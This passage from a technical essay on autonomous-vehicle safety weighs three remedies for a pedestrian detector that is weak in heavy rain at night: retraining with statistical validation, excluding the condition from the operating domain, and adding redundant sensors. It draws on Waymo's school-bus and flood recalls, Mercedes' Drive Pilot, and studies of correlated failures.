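| 0.2% (target) | about 1,500 | 1.5 years |
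| 0.01% (present rate elsewhere) | about 30,000 | 30 years |

The detector also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, half the target, would pass only about 22% of the time. For an 80% chance, it would need a rate of about 0.015%, close to its rate outside the slice. The team can instead plan a longer test that allows one or two misses. To support the same claim, the test would need about 2,400 conflicts with one miss and about 3,100 with two.

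These numbers are valid only if the conflicts are independent, and staged crossings on the same wet night are not. Survey statisticians correct for this with a "design effect" of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 crossings a night and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The team would need roughly 8,850 crossings, spread over 177 nights, to match 1,500 independent ones.

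Frequent updates also limit the road evidence for each version. If the team releases a new detector every three months, each version meets about 250 rainy-night conflicts before the next replaces it. Even with no misses, 250 conflicts show only that the miss rate is below about 1.2%, a bound higher than the miss rate the team started with. The team can count road experience with one version towards the next only if it can argue that the two behave alike in the rain.

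A fleet that has kept recordings of three years of rainy-night conflicts could train on half of them and test each new version on the other half within days. But if the team tries one version after another on the same test recordings and releases the first that passes, a clean result no longer gives 95% confidence. Replay is also limited to testing the detector, because the recorded car cannot brake differently in response to a new detection.

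Showing only that the retrained detector's miss rate is below 1% takes less evidence. About four months without a miss would be enough, and that may justify installing the detector. It would not justify assuming that the collision rate has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level. If retraining had achieved nothing, the first miss would come after about 100 conflicts on average, or roughly five weeks of fleet driving, so gathering this evidence on the road exposes pedestrians to some risk.

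### Waymo's school-bus recall

The behaviour of Waymo's robotaxis around school buses is a detailed public case of a software fix and what followed. According to the recall filing, the fault was in how the software prioritised one behaviour over another, not in perception. The case is therefore relevant to software fixes in general but provides little evidence on whether retraining can help a detector in the rain.

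In Texas, for example, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its visual stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo's vehicles sometimes stopped but drove on too early. The company explained why in its recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it ranked clearing the path above staying stopped.

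The fault was thus a side effect of an update. A test of whether the new method predicted traffic better could easily have missed it, because the fault arose from how the predictions interacted with an older rule about giving way.

Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus close to children getting off. The regulator noted that Waymo's vehicles covered about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction in every affected car, outside its normal release schedule, so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. It filed a recall of 3,067 units on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 related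 traffic citations, dated 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more illegal school bus passes in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in encounters with school buses. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company about a letter from the district listing 19 incidents. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

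When Waymo filed the recall, nobody could have learned much about the fix from the citation record. Twelve citations in 51 days is a rate of about 1.6 a week. Even if there had been no citations in the 23 days between the end of the roll-out and the filing, that would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate had fallen by at least about 45%. Demonstrating a tenfold fall would have taken about 18 weeks without a citation, and longer if that period included school holidays.

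At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. On 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

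The correction to the software's priorities could not have prevented that error. The question also suggests a perception problem, in which the software could not classify the bus's signals with enough confidence, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Meanwhile, Waymo and the district had worked together to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

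On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, in which NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

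Violations continued after the fix, since "a majority" of the incidents came then, but the fix may still have reduced their rate. About 8 weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the roll-out, and about 50 more passed before the query. If the incidents had divided evenly between the two periods, the weekly rate would have fallen to about a sixth. If more than about 86% had come after the fix, the rate would have risen. School holidays and changes in fleet size would shift these figures, and without the total, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which case is closer to the truth.

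Comparing Waymo with human drivers is no easier. School Bus Fleet reported that Austin's officials attribute the vast majority of the district's thousands of stop-arm violations to human drivers, but humans also drive most of the cars that encounter a school bus. Waymo would need to show the rate of violations per encounter for both its own cars and human drivers.

Austin's school district had asked for Waymo's cars to be kept off the road in the mornings and afternoons while students were using the buses, a measure that did not depend on the software fix. It repeated the request in January 2026. Waymo did suspend freeway driving that November while it was still developing a remedy for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

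## Excluding the condition from the operational design domain

The pause that Austin's school district requested was an ODD restriction by time of day. Such restrictions appeal to operators because they don't require repairing the software first, but they reduce the service.

### Permanent, temporary and runtime restriction

A permanent exclusion is part of the product's definition. BMW's traffic-jam system, for example, does not drive itself faster than 60 km/h, and a robotaxi company could decide never to carry passengers in heavy rain at night. Its developers would not have to prove that the detector works in those conditions, but they would have to prove that the cars stay out of them. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* requires this proof for a complete safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate.

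A team can exclude a condition temporarily while it works on a remedy. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 and began to return on 25 June with changed software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). However, California later barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

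The team has to decide what evidence will end a temporary exclusion, and the exclusion makes that evidence harder to collect. If the example fleet stops operating for 90% of its rainy-night hours, the 1,500 conflicts needed to validate the retrained detector take 15 years to collect instead of a year and a half. The team therefore needs staged crossings, or deliberate drives in the rain with a safety driver on board. In TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, made a similar point about floods, saying that Waymo needs data on such situations, which probably means a lot of driving, some of it under human supervision.

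A vehicle can also restrict its own ODD as conditions change. Ian Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo proposed this in 2018, mainly as a response to failures inside the vehicle. The vehicle carries a machine-readable version of its ODD, which it shrinks when it loses a capability. A car whose side radar has failed, for example, might keep driving but avoid roads that require lane changes. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* describes a proof of concept of the same idea.

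In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020), health monitors report the state of the system to a manager, which determines the current "restricted operational domain". A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within its specification, and a supervisor selects the driving mode, including emergency manoeuvres. The 2018 design did not specify how these results should reach the software that plans ordinary driving. Nolte and colleagues want the planning software to receive them so that the car can choose a different route or manoeuvre before it needs an emergency manoeuvre. They also want a faster fallback layer, because planning decisions can take seconds.

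To restrict the domain for a weak slice, this design would need a different input, such as the weather. In heavy rain at night, every component of the example car is healthy, so health monitors would detect no fault.

### How operators put a restriction into effect

The simplest way for an operator to exclude a condition is to mark the affected roads on its map as closed to its vehicles, so that the route planner avoids them. This suits conditions that stay in one place, such as a badly marked junction or an underpass that often floods. Rainstorms move, so for weather the operator combines forecasts, official alerts, radar and reports from its own cars, and stops sending vehicles into an area when the readings cross a threshold.

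A speed cap keeps the vehicle in the condition but removes the combination of the condition and high speed. Suppose the detector finds pedestrians reliably in heavy rain at night only once they are within 15 metres. If the car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road, its stopping distance in metres from a speed of v metres per second is

d = 0.5 · v + v² / (2 · 5)

At 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, this comes to exactly 15 metres. The team could keep serving streets where 36 km/h is a reasonable speed and drop the faster ones. But the cap leaves no margin and would not protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses even at close range.

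Restricting hours of service is the least precise way to exclude a condition. A fleet that stops at sunset to avoid rainy nights also loses the dry ones. If 40% of its driving takes place after dark, it gives up all of that to avoid the 2% that takes place on rainy nights.

Operators can't always choose these limits alone. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the ODD of a driverless fleet, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* cites the department's 21 November 2025 approval of an expanded ODD.

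### Can anything measure the condition?

A safety case can claim that excluding a condition removes its risk only if the team defines the condition in terms that a sensor or data feed can measure. Someone or something must also recognise the condition before the vehicle enters it, and whoever controls the vehicle must obey the limit. A vehicle caught inside the condition must be able to leave safely. Even then, the lost trips may carry risks of their own, and the company and its customers have to accept the loss of service.

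*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the conditions the vehicle's sensors measure at the moment satisfy the ODD specification. For rainy nights the specification might read

permitted = NOT (rainfall > 8 mm per hour AND sun below the horizon)

A computer can evaluate this instantly, but obtaining the rainfall figure for the car's current street is hard. *Formalization* reports that methods for measuring current conditions are still largely unstandardised.

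The threshold may also measure the wrong quantity. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that ODD limits written for the whole system do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to a learned model. Drops on the lens and glare on the asphalt affect the camera, but the rule limits rainfall in millimetres per hour. Six millimetres an hour blown straight at the lens could be worse for detection than ten falling on a sheltered street. The team should therefore plot the miss rate against the quantity it plans to limit before writing that limit into the ODD.

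Low sun is about the easiest condition to handle in this way. The sun's height h above the horizon follows from the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (its seasonal position north or south of the equator) and the hour angle H, which is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon:

sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

At 30° north, roughly the latitude of Austin and Houston, the equinox sun rises due east and takes about 46 minutes to climb to 10°. If the camera has trouble when the sun is straight ahead and below that height, the route planner can avoid eastbound streets only during those 46 minutes, and it can schedule this years in advance. Clouds and tall buildings will make some of the detours unnecessary, and a delayed car needs to check the time again before each turn, but both problems are manageable.

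Excluding a slice from the ODD is harder when the slice is defined by people. Suppose the detector misses wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians. The operator cannot control who crosses a public road, so writing "no wheelchair users" into the ODD would protect nobody. The car cannot enforce the limit either, because it would have to spot wheelchair users with the same detector that misses them. The operator could avoid hospitals and care homes, but if this removed 30% of the encounters, 70% of the risk would remain, and the company would have withdrawn its service from places where many wheelchair users need a ride. The team has to detect these pedestrians better, with the same sensors or additional ones, or make the cars drive more slowly everywhere.

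### Recognising the condition in time, and getting out

Recognition has to come early enough to act on. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes a forecast for this purpose. The system estimates the values G of the ODD variables k steps ahead, using the data D collected up to the present time t, and calculates the probability that they will lie outside the permitted range 𝒢. It issues a warning if

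Pr(G at time t + k is outside 𝒢 | D) > warning threshold

and a critical warning if the probability also exceeds a second, higher threshold.

Such a forecast can give little warning of fog that forms within minutes. Suppose the ODD requires 200 metres of visibility, and visibility falls steadily from 1,000 metres to 100 in five minutes. The car reaches the limit after about four and a half minutes, so it cannot finish a trip with 15 minutes left. If it starts looking for somewhere to stop when visibility drops to 400 metres, it has about 67 seconds, in which it covers about 1.85 km at 100 km/h. This may be enough on a road with frequent exits, but not on a long bridge. A car that drives into a fog bank already on the road gets much less warning. The operator could cancel service on every evening when fog might form, but would then lose many evenings that stay clear.

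The limit is easiest to enforce in software. If a level 2 car's limit appears only in the owner's manual, compliance depends on drivers, who may be most inclined to use the system on a tiring drive in heavy rain at night. A robotaxi company controls both the software and the dispatching, so it mainly has to ensure that every car has the current map and that staff cannot send a car into a closed area by mistake.

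Some vehicles will still be on the road when conditions move outside the ODD, which is known as ODD exit. *Setting AI in context* (2022) points out that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside the ODD. Excluding a condition can make this problem worse. Once the team has excluded heavy rain at night, it has less reason to test the detector there, so later versions may perform worse when heavy rain starts during a night trip. The team should keep testing the excluded condition, at least for the manoeuvres a car needs to get out of it.

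### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Perception worked in this case, but the response was weak, since on faster roads Waymo's cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

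The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The restriction applied to all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation. The company's safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. Waymo filed it in early May, with the restriction as an interim remedy while it developed the final one. It also suspended its San Antonio service, which it had launched only in late February.

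This speed is the main advantage of exclusion. By comparison, the school bus correction took about eight weeks.

A month later, on 20 May, storms flooded parts of Atlanta, and another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded street and got stuck despite the restriction. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC that the flooding had come before any flash flood advisory, and that official alerts were only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. One car needed recovery, and the storm "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

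One of the paper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was a passenger that evening and got stuck three times on what is normally a 20-minute trip. By Knudsen's account, the car first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. It later entered a flooded road at normal speed. The third time, it took the lane with deeper water under a bridge while other cars got through in the next lane. Knudsen completed the trip after two and a half hours, in an Uber with a human driver.

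The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* described the interim remedy as a software patch that had failed. The recall filing describes a change in where and when the cars could drive, so the Atlanta incidents are better evidence about exclusion than about repair. They also show more than one weakness. Waymo's explanation implies that recognition came too late. But the restriction concerned higher-speed roads, and the empty car was on a Midtown street that may not have counted as one. If it didn't, the written limit would have left the street open even with a perfect forecast. Knudsen's car entered the water at normal speed, which suggests that it had not detected the flood at all, whereas in the April defect the car had detected the water and slowed. In the church car park, a car got into trouble while trying to leave a dangerous condition.

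By 21 May Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio was still closed, so Waymo was not operating in five of the 11 cities where it offered paid rides. Closing a whole city makes it much easier to recognise when the exclusion applies, because nobody has to predict which street will flood, but it also stops every trip on dry streets.

Excessive caution on the road also causes problems. Witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today said that in early May a Waymo car stalled at water on an Austin street while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty.

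Karlis (2026), in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers after flood waters swept away*, reported the return of the San Antonio service on 17 September, after passengers had waited almost five months. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), Waymo had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to changing weather and had improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and navigate around it. Waymo had thus worked on both the exclusion and the driving software. Its cars had also driven in the city without customers for a few weeks before the service reopened.

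Waymo does not appear to have filed a final remedy for the recall by early December 2026, although NHTSA had asked for an amended report in its letter of 11 May (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). The company also still uses temporary exclusion, and on 18 November it suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

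### What the example fleet would give up

Suppose the example team adopts a weather rule that correctly identifies 90% of the hours of heavy rain at night, and parks the fleet during those hours. This removes 18,000 of the 20,000 hours in the slice. Collisions in the slice fall from 1.0 to 0.1 a year, and the fleet's total falls from 1.49 to 0.59. Successful retraining would have brought the total to 0.69, so on these figures exclusion does slightly better. It also takes effect at once, but the fleet loses at least 1.8% of its service.

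The figure of 0.1 holds only if the hours the rule misses are no more dangerous than other rainy-night hours. Atlanta gives reason to doubt this, since sudden storms are the hardest to forecast and the most likely to catch cars mid-trip. If the missed hours were twice as dangerous as the average rainy-night hour, 0.2 collisions would remain. A pedestrian who meets one of these cars in the rain is also no safer than before, because the collision rate per hour in the condition has not fallen.

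The 1.8% is a minimum because it assumes the rule never parks the fleet unnecessarily. Any real rule will sometimes do so, since rain is patchy and cars have to be off the road before a storm arrives. The fleet drives 980,000 hours a year outside the slice, so false alarms in even a small share of those hours would lose many hours of service.

| Slice hours removed | Other hours removed | Slice collisions left per year | Service lost |
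|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 90% | none | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.1 | 3.8% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.01 | 11.8% |

The last step gives up by far the most hours per collision prevented. The rule in the third row excludes 37,600 hours and prevents 0.9 collisions in the slice. The strictest rule excludes another 80,200 hours and prevents 0.09 more. A team that wanted fewer than 0.1 collisions would probably do better to combine a moderate exclusion with another measure than to keep tightening the rule.

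An annual percentage also doesn't show when the loss occurs. Most of it falls on a few wet nights, when people may be especially keen to get a taxi. Smith called Waymo's pause right in the short term, but argued that in the long term a robotaxi service has to function in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

The passengers still have to get home, which affects the safety calculation. If human drivers took over all 18,000 excluded hours and hit pedestrians at a rate of 10 per million hours on rainy nights, they would cause 0.18 collisions a year, so the exclusion would reduce the total from 1.0 to 0.28. If human drivers were as bad as the robotaxis in these conditions, at 50 per million hours, the exclusion would prevent no collisions, and 0.9 a year would involve human-driven cars instead of robotaxis. The robotaxi company would record 0.1 collisions a year in both cases. Some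 passengers would stay at home, which is safer, and others would walk, which would put more pedestrians out in heavy rain at night.

### Drive Pilot and the cost of many limits

Permanent exclusions can also make a system too limited to be worth buying. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first level 3 system on sale in the United States and cost customers $2,500 a year. According to Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, it worked only on certain highways in Nevada and California, at up to 40 mph, by day, in good weather, and where the car could read the lane markings.

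Such limits multiply. Imagine an owner who spends 30% of driving time on suitable highways, 20% of that in traffic slower than 40 mph, 70% of that in daylight and 80% of that in good weather. The system is then available for

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 3.4%

of the owner's driving. If the owner drives 400 hours a year, this comes to about 13 hours, at nearly $190 an hour. None of the four limits looks unreasonable by itself, and a review that considered them one at a time might well approve them all.

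In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class. A spokesman said the company did not want to offer a system that had little benefit for customers. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手"判死刑"！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the decision to low demand and infrequent use, and adds that Mercedes also dropped the system from the revised EQS. Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot, which automated driving only under narrow conditions, with a level 2 system that requires driver supervision but covers city streets as well as highways.

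The limits were one reason among several. Drive Pilot was also expensive to build, and Mercedes told WardsAuto that certifying a level 3 system state by state in the US remained complex. At that time the company still planned a later level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, which would have removed the tightest of the old limits. By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying that the early level 3 system had limited practical value, and was planning to go straight to level 4, with production some time after 2030. Burzer said that launching a technology too early can mean having to go back and study what customers need, according to 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026).

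## Adding redundant sensors

A second sensor may detect pedestrians who leave no usable trace in the camera image, which retraining cannot do. It also lets the fleet keep carrying passengers on rainy nights. How much risk it removes depends mostly on how often it misses the same pedestrians as the camera.

### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
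| Camera | Brightness and colour in fine detail; software has to infer distance | Darkness, glare, fog, water or dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance to surfaces, from the return time of laser pulses | Fog, spray, heavy rain and snow, which scatter the pulses; distant or dark surfaces |
| Radar | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Small or weakly reflecting objects; clutter from metal |
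| Thermal camera | Heat given off by surfaces | Small temperature differences, such as a soaked coat against a cool street; dense fog and heavy rain |

Because these weaknesses differ, one sensor can keep working in conditions that impair another. For example, low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring range, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Lidar and thermal cameras work in complete darkness. Rain and fog generally scatter radar waves less than laser pulses, according to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026).

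Radar has a reputation for working in bad weather, but it can miss pedestrians, which the example team needs to find on rainy nights. *TransCAR* (2023) found that the radars in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians in the training set. Those radars had a narrow vertical field of view and wide beams that blur small objects. Newer "4D" radars also measure height, so these figures may be too pessimistic for current hardware. The team should still test any candidate sensor on pedestrians in heavy rain before relying on it.

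### Combining two channels

A redundant channel can find the pedestrian itself, whereas a monitor only judges another channel's output. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) proposes a simple monitor for errors in the position and speed of detected objects, and notes that checking for missed objects takes a redundant sensor. A monitor that recognises a blinded camera can make the car slow down, but it cannot tell the planner where the pedestrian is. (A disagreement between two channels can also serve as an alarm.)

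In early fusion, a single network receives data from all the sensors, either raw or after some processing. It can combine a faint shape in the image with a few lidar points and detect a person whom neither sensor would reveal alone. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule merges the resulting lists of objects. Late fusion loses the faint evidence, but one channel can keep working when the other fails. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) argued for this kind of separation at Intel, with one channel that can drive on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar. Weast objected that a single fused channel may depend on all its sensors and fail when mud covers one lens.

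The merging rule strongly affects the miss rate. Suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians in the slice, as before, and a second and a third channel each miss 5%. If all the misses are independent, the options compare as follows.

| Rule for accepting a detection | Pedestrians missed | Errors needed for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | one, by the camera |
| Either of two channels | 0.05% | one, by either channel |
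| Both of two channels | 5.95% | two at once |
| Any two of three channels | 0.35% | two at once |

Accepting a detection from either channel gives the fewest misses, but the number of false alarms is nearly the sum of both channels' false alarms. If the camera and the new channel each cause one false hard braking per 1,000 hours, the fleet goes from 1,000 such events a year to about 2,000. Weast considered this mainly a matter of comfort, provided that other drivers keep a safe distance. On a wet road at night they often don't, and each false braking then risks a rear-end collision. The new channel may also raise more false alarms than the camera. *VaLID* (2024) used camera detections to verify the results of a lidar detector that produced false detections even at high confidence.

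Requiring both channels to agree would be a serious mistake here, because the car would miss almost six times as many pedestrians as with the camera alone. The team could instead accept detections from either channel only in heavy rain at night. That would confine the extra false braking to 2% of the fleet's hours, but the car would have to recognise those conditions.

### The joint miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of the two channels and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same pedestrian is

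P(both miss) = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the result for independent channels, where ρ is 0. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the channels miss together than they would if they were independent. With miss rates of 1% and 5%, the square root is about 0.0217. The formula then gives these results for a car that accepts a detection from either channel.

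| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the camera's misses that the second channel also misses | Collisions in the slice per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.16% | 16% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 27% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.48% | 48% | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.44 | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the two channels' misses makes the combined miss rate almost ten times higher than it would be if the misses were independent. The increase is this large because the camera's misses are rare, and the second channel helps only when it detects the particular people the camera missed. At a correlation of about 0.44, the highest possible with these two miss rates, it detects none of them.

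Whether the sensor is the best or the worst option so far therefore depends on whether its misses are independent of the camera's. If they are, the fleet's total falls from 1.49 collisions a year to 0.54, lower than with successful retraining (0.69) or the weather rule (0.59). With a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to 0.97. These totals leave out any benefit in other conditions. If the second channel caught half the pedestrians the camera misses elsewhere, it would prevent about another 0.25 collisions a year, bringing the total at a correlation of 0.2 close to that of retraining.

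Developers have also used independence to reduce testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that testing its sensing target directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, so it relies instead on errors in different sensor systems being approximately independent. In Weast's simpler version, two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together once in 100 million hours, well within the goal of once in 10 million. But with a correlation of just 0.01, the formula gives a joint failure about once in a million hours, which misses the goal by a factor of ten.

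The team cannot avoid the testing by measuring the correlation instead. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) showed that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. The same is true in the rain example, where a joint miss rate of 0.2% means the second channel may miss at most 20% of the people the camera misses. To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs 14 camera misses in which the second channel detects the person every time. The fleet needs about 1,400 conflicts to collect 14 misses, and a direct test needs about 1,500.

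### Why channels fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one condition defeats both channels. The classic evidence comes from software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea that separately written programs fail independently, so that a majority vote would hide most errors. Working from the same specification and without discussing it with one another, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

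The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them passed more than 99.9% of a million random tests. If they had failed independently at their separate rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255. Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so having studied at the same university does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

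Knight and Leveson cautioned that other applications might give different results, and added that multiple versions could still improve reliability. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, a worthwhile improvement but far smaller than independent failures would have allowed.

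Neural networks also tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and everyday images. The correlation between their errors was above 0.7 when they learned from the same images and around 0.6 when they learned from separate ones. Changing the architecture made hardly any difference. When each network saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the correlation fell to about 0.25. This suggests that adding a second sensor helps more than adding a second network on the same camera, though the experiment used toy images and no real lidar or radar.

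In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on real sensor data from nuScenes and recorded which of them found each object. The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians, the lidar detector missed 50.8%, and both missed 37.1%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 29.4%, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.31. The lidar detector found 49% of all pedestrians but only 36% of those the camera detector missed.

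The miss rates are high partly because they include people who are far away or largely hidden, and because a badly placed box counts as a miss. Distance also produces some of the correlation, because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect. The correlation is about 0.40 across all object types and distances, but about 0.16 for objects within 10 metres. The 0.16 figure is probably more relevant to a car about to reach a crossing, but neither figure is specific to rainy nights, because the study did not separate results by weather. The correlation also cannot be assumed to hold for channels with much lower miss rates. Still, these results suggest that zero correlation is a poor default assumption for the rain example.

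In heavy rain at night, the rain is an obvious common cause of failure, since it can smear the camera image and scatter the lidar's pulses. A parked van can hide a pedestrian from both sensors. If annotators labelled both training sets from the camera images, both networks may have learned to ignore the same dim figures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also describes faults in the equipment around the sensors. Delayed or frozen data can corrupt the input before fusion, and a calibration error can shift one sensor's objects relative to the other's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Engineers can look for these causes one by one and remove some of them, for example by cleaning the sensors separately or labelling each training set from its own data.

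### Measured performance in fog, rain and snow

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, compared combinations of sensors on K-Radar, a dataset with synchronised camera, lidar and 4D radar recordings in many kinds of weather. Its test set has 17,536 samples. The scores below are average precision, in per cent, for detecting cars in a bird's-eye view. The first two columns show results for one detector, with and without lidar, and the last two show results for another, with and without a camera.

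| Weather | Camera and radar | Camera, radar and lidar | Lidar and radar | Lidar, radar and camera, with RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| Fog | 66.3 | 87.1 | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 40.0 | 67.1 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 32.4 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Heavy snow | 40.4 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Adding lidar improved the camera and radar system in every condition, by 27 points in rain but only 9 in heavy snow. Every combination scored better in fog than in normal weather, probably because the foggy recordings show easier scenes. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than those between rows. The low scores in sleet and heavy snow are consistent with weather that degrades all three sensors together.

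Adding the camera to the lidar and radar model raised its total score only from 77.5 to 77.8 when Park and colleagues trained the three-sensor model jointly in the ordinary way. On recordings where snow, rain or fog completely covered the camera's view, adding the camera lowered the score from 59.0 to 55.6 with this detector and from 38.8 to 25.4 with another. By estimating which parts of each image are reliable and suppressing the rest, RAF kept the scores at 59.0 and 38.4. An extra sensor can therefore make detection worse if the fusion network has not learned when to ignore it.

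These results concern cars, and average precision does not show how many pedestrians a vehicle would never detect as it approached them. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection* also warns that many such evaluations use the same kinds of weather for training and testing, so performance could be worse in a kind of storm the detector was not trained on.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla relies on cameras for automated driving, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) contrasts the view of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, with Waymo's.

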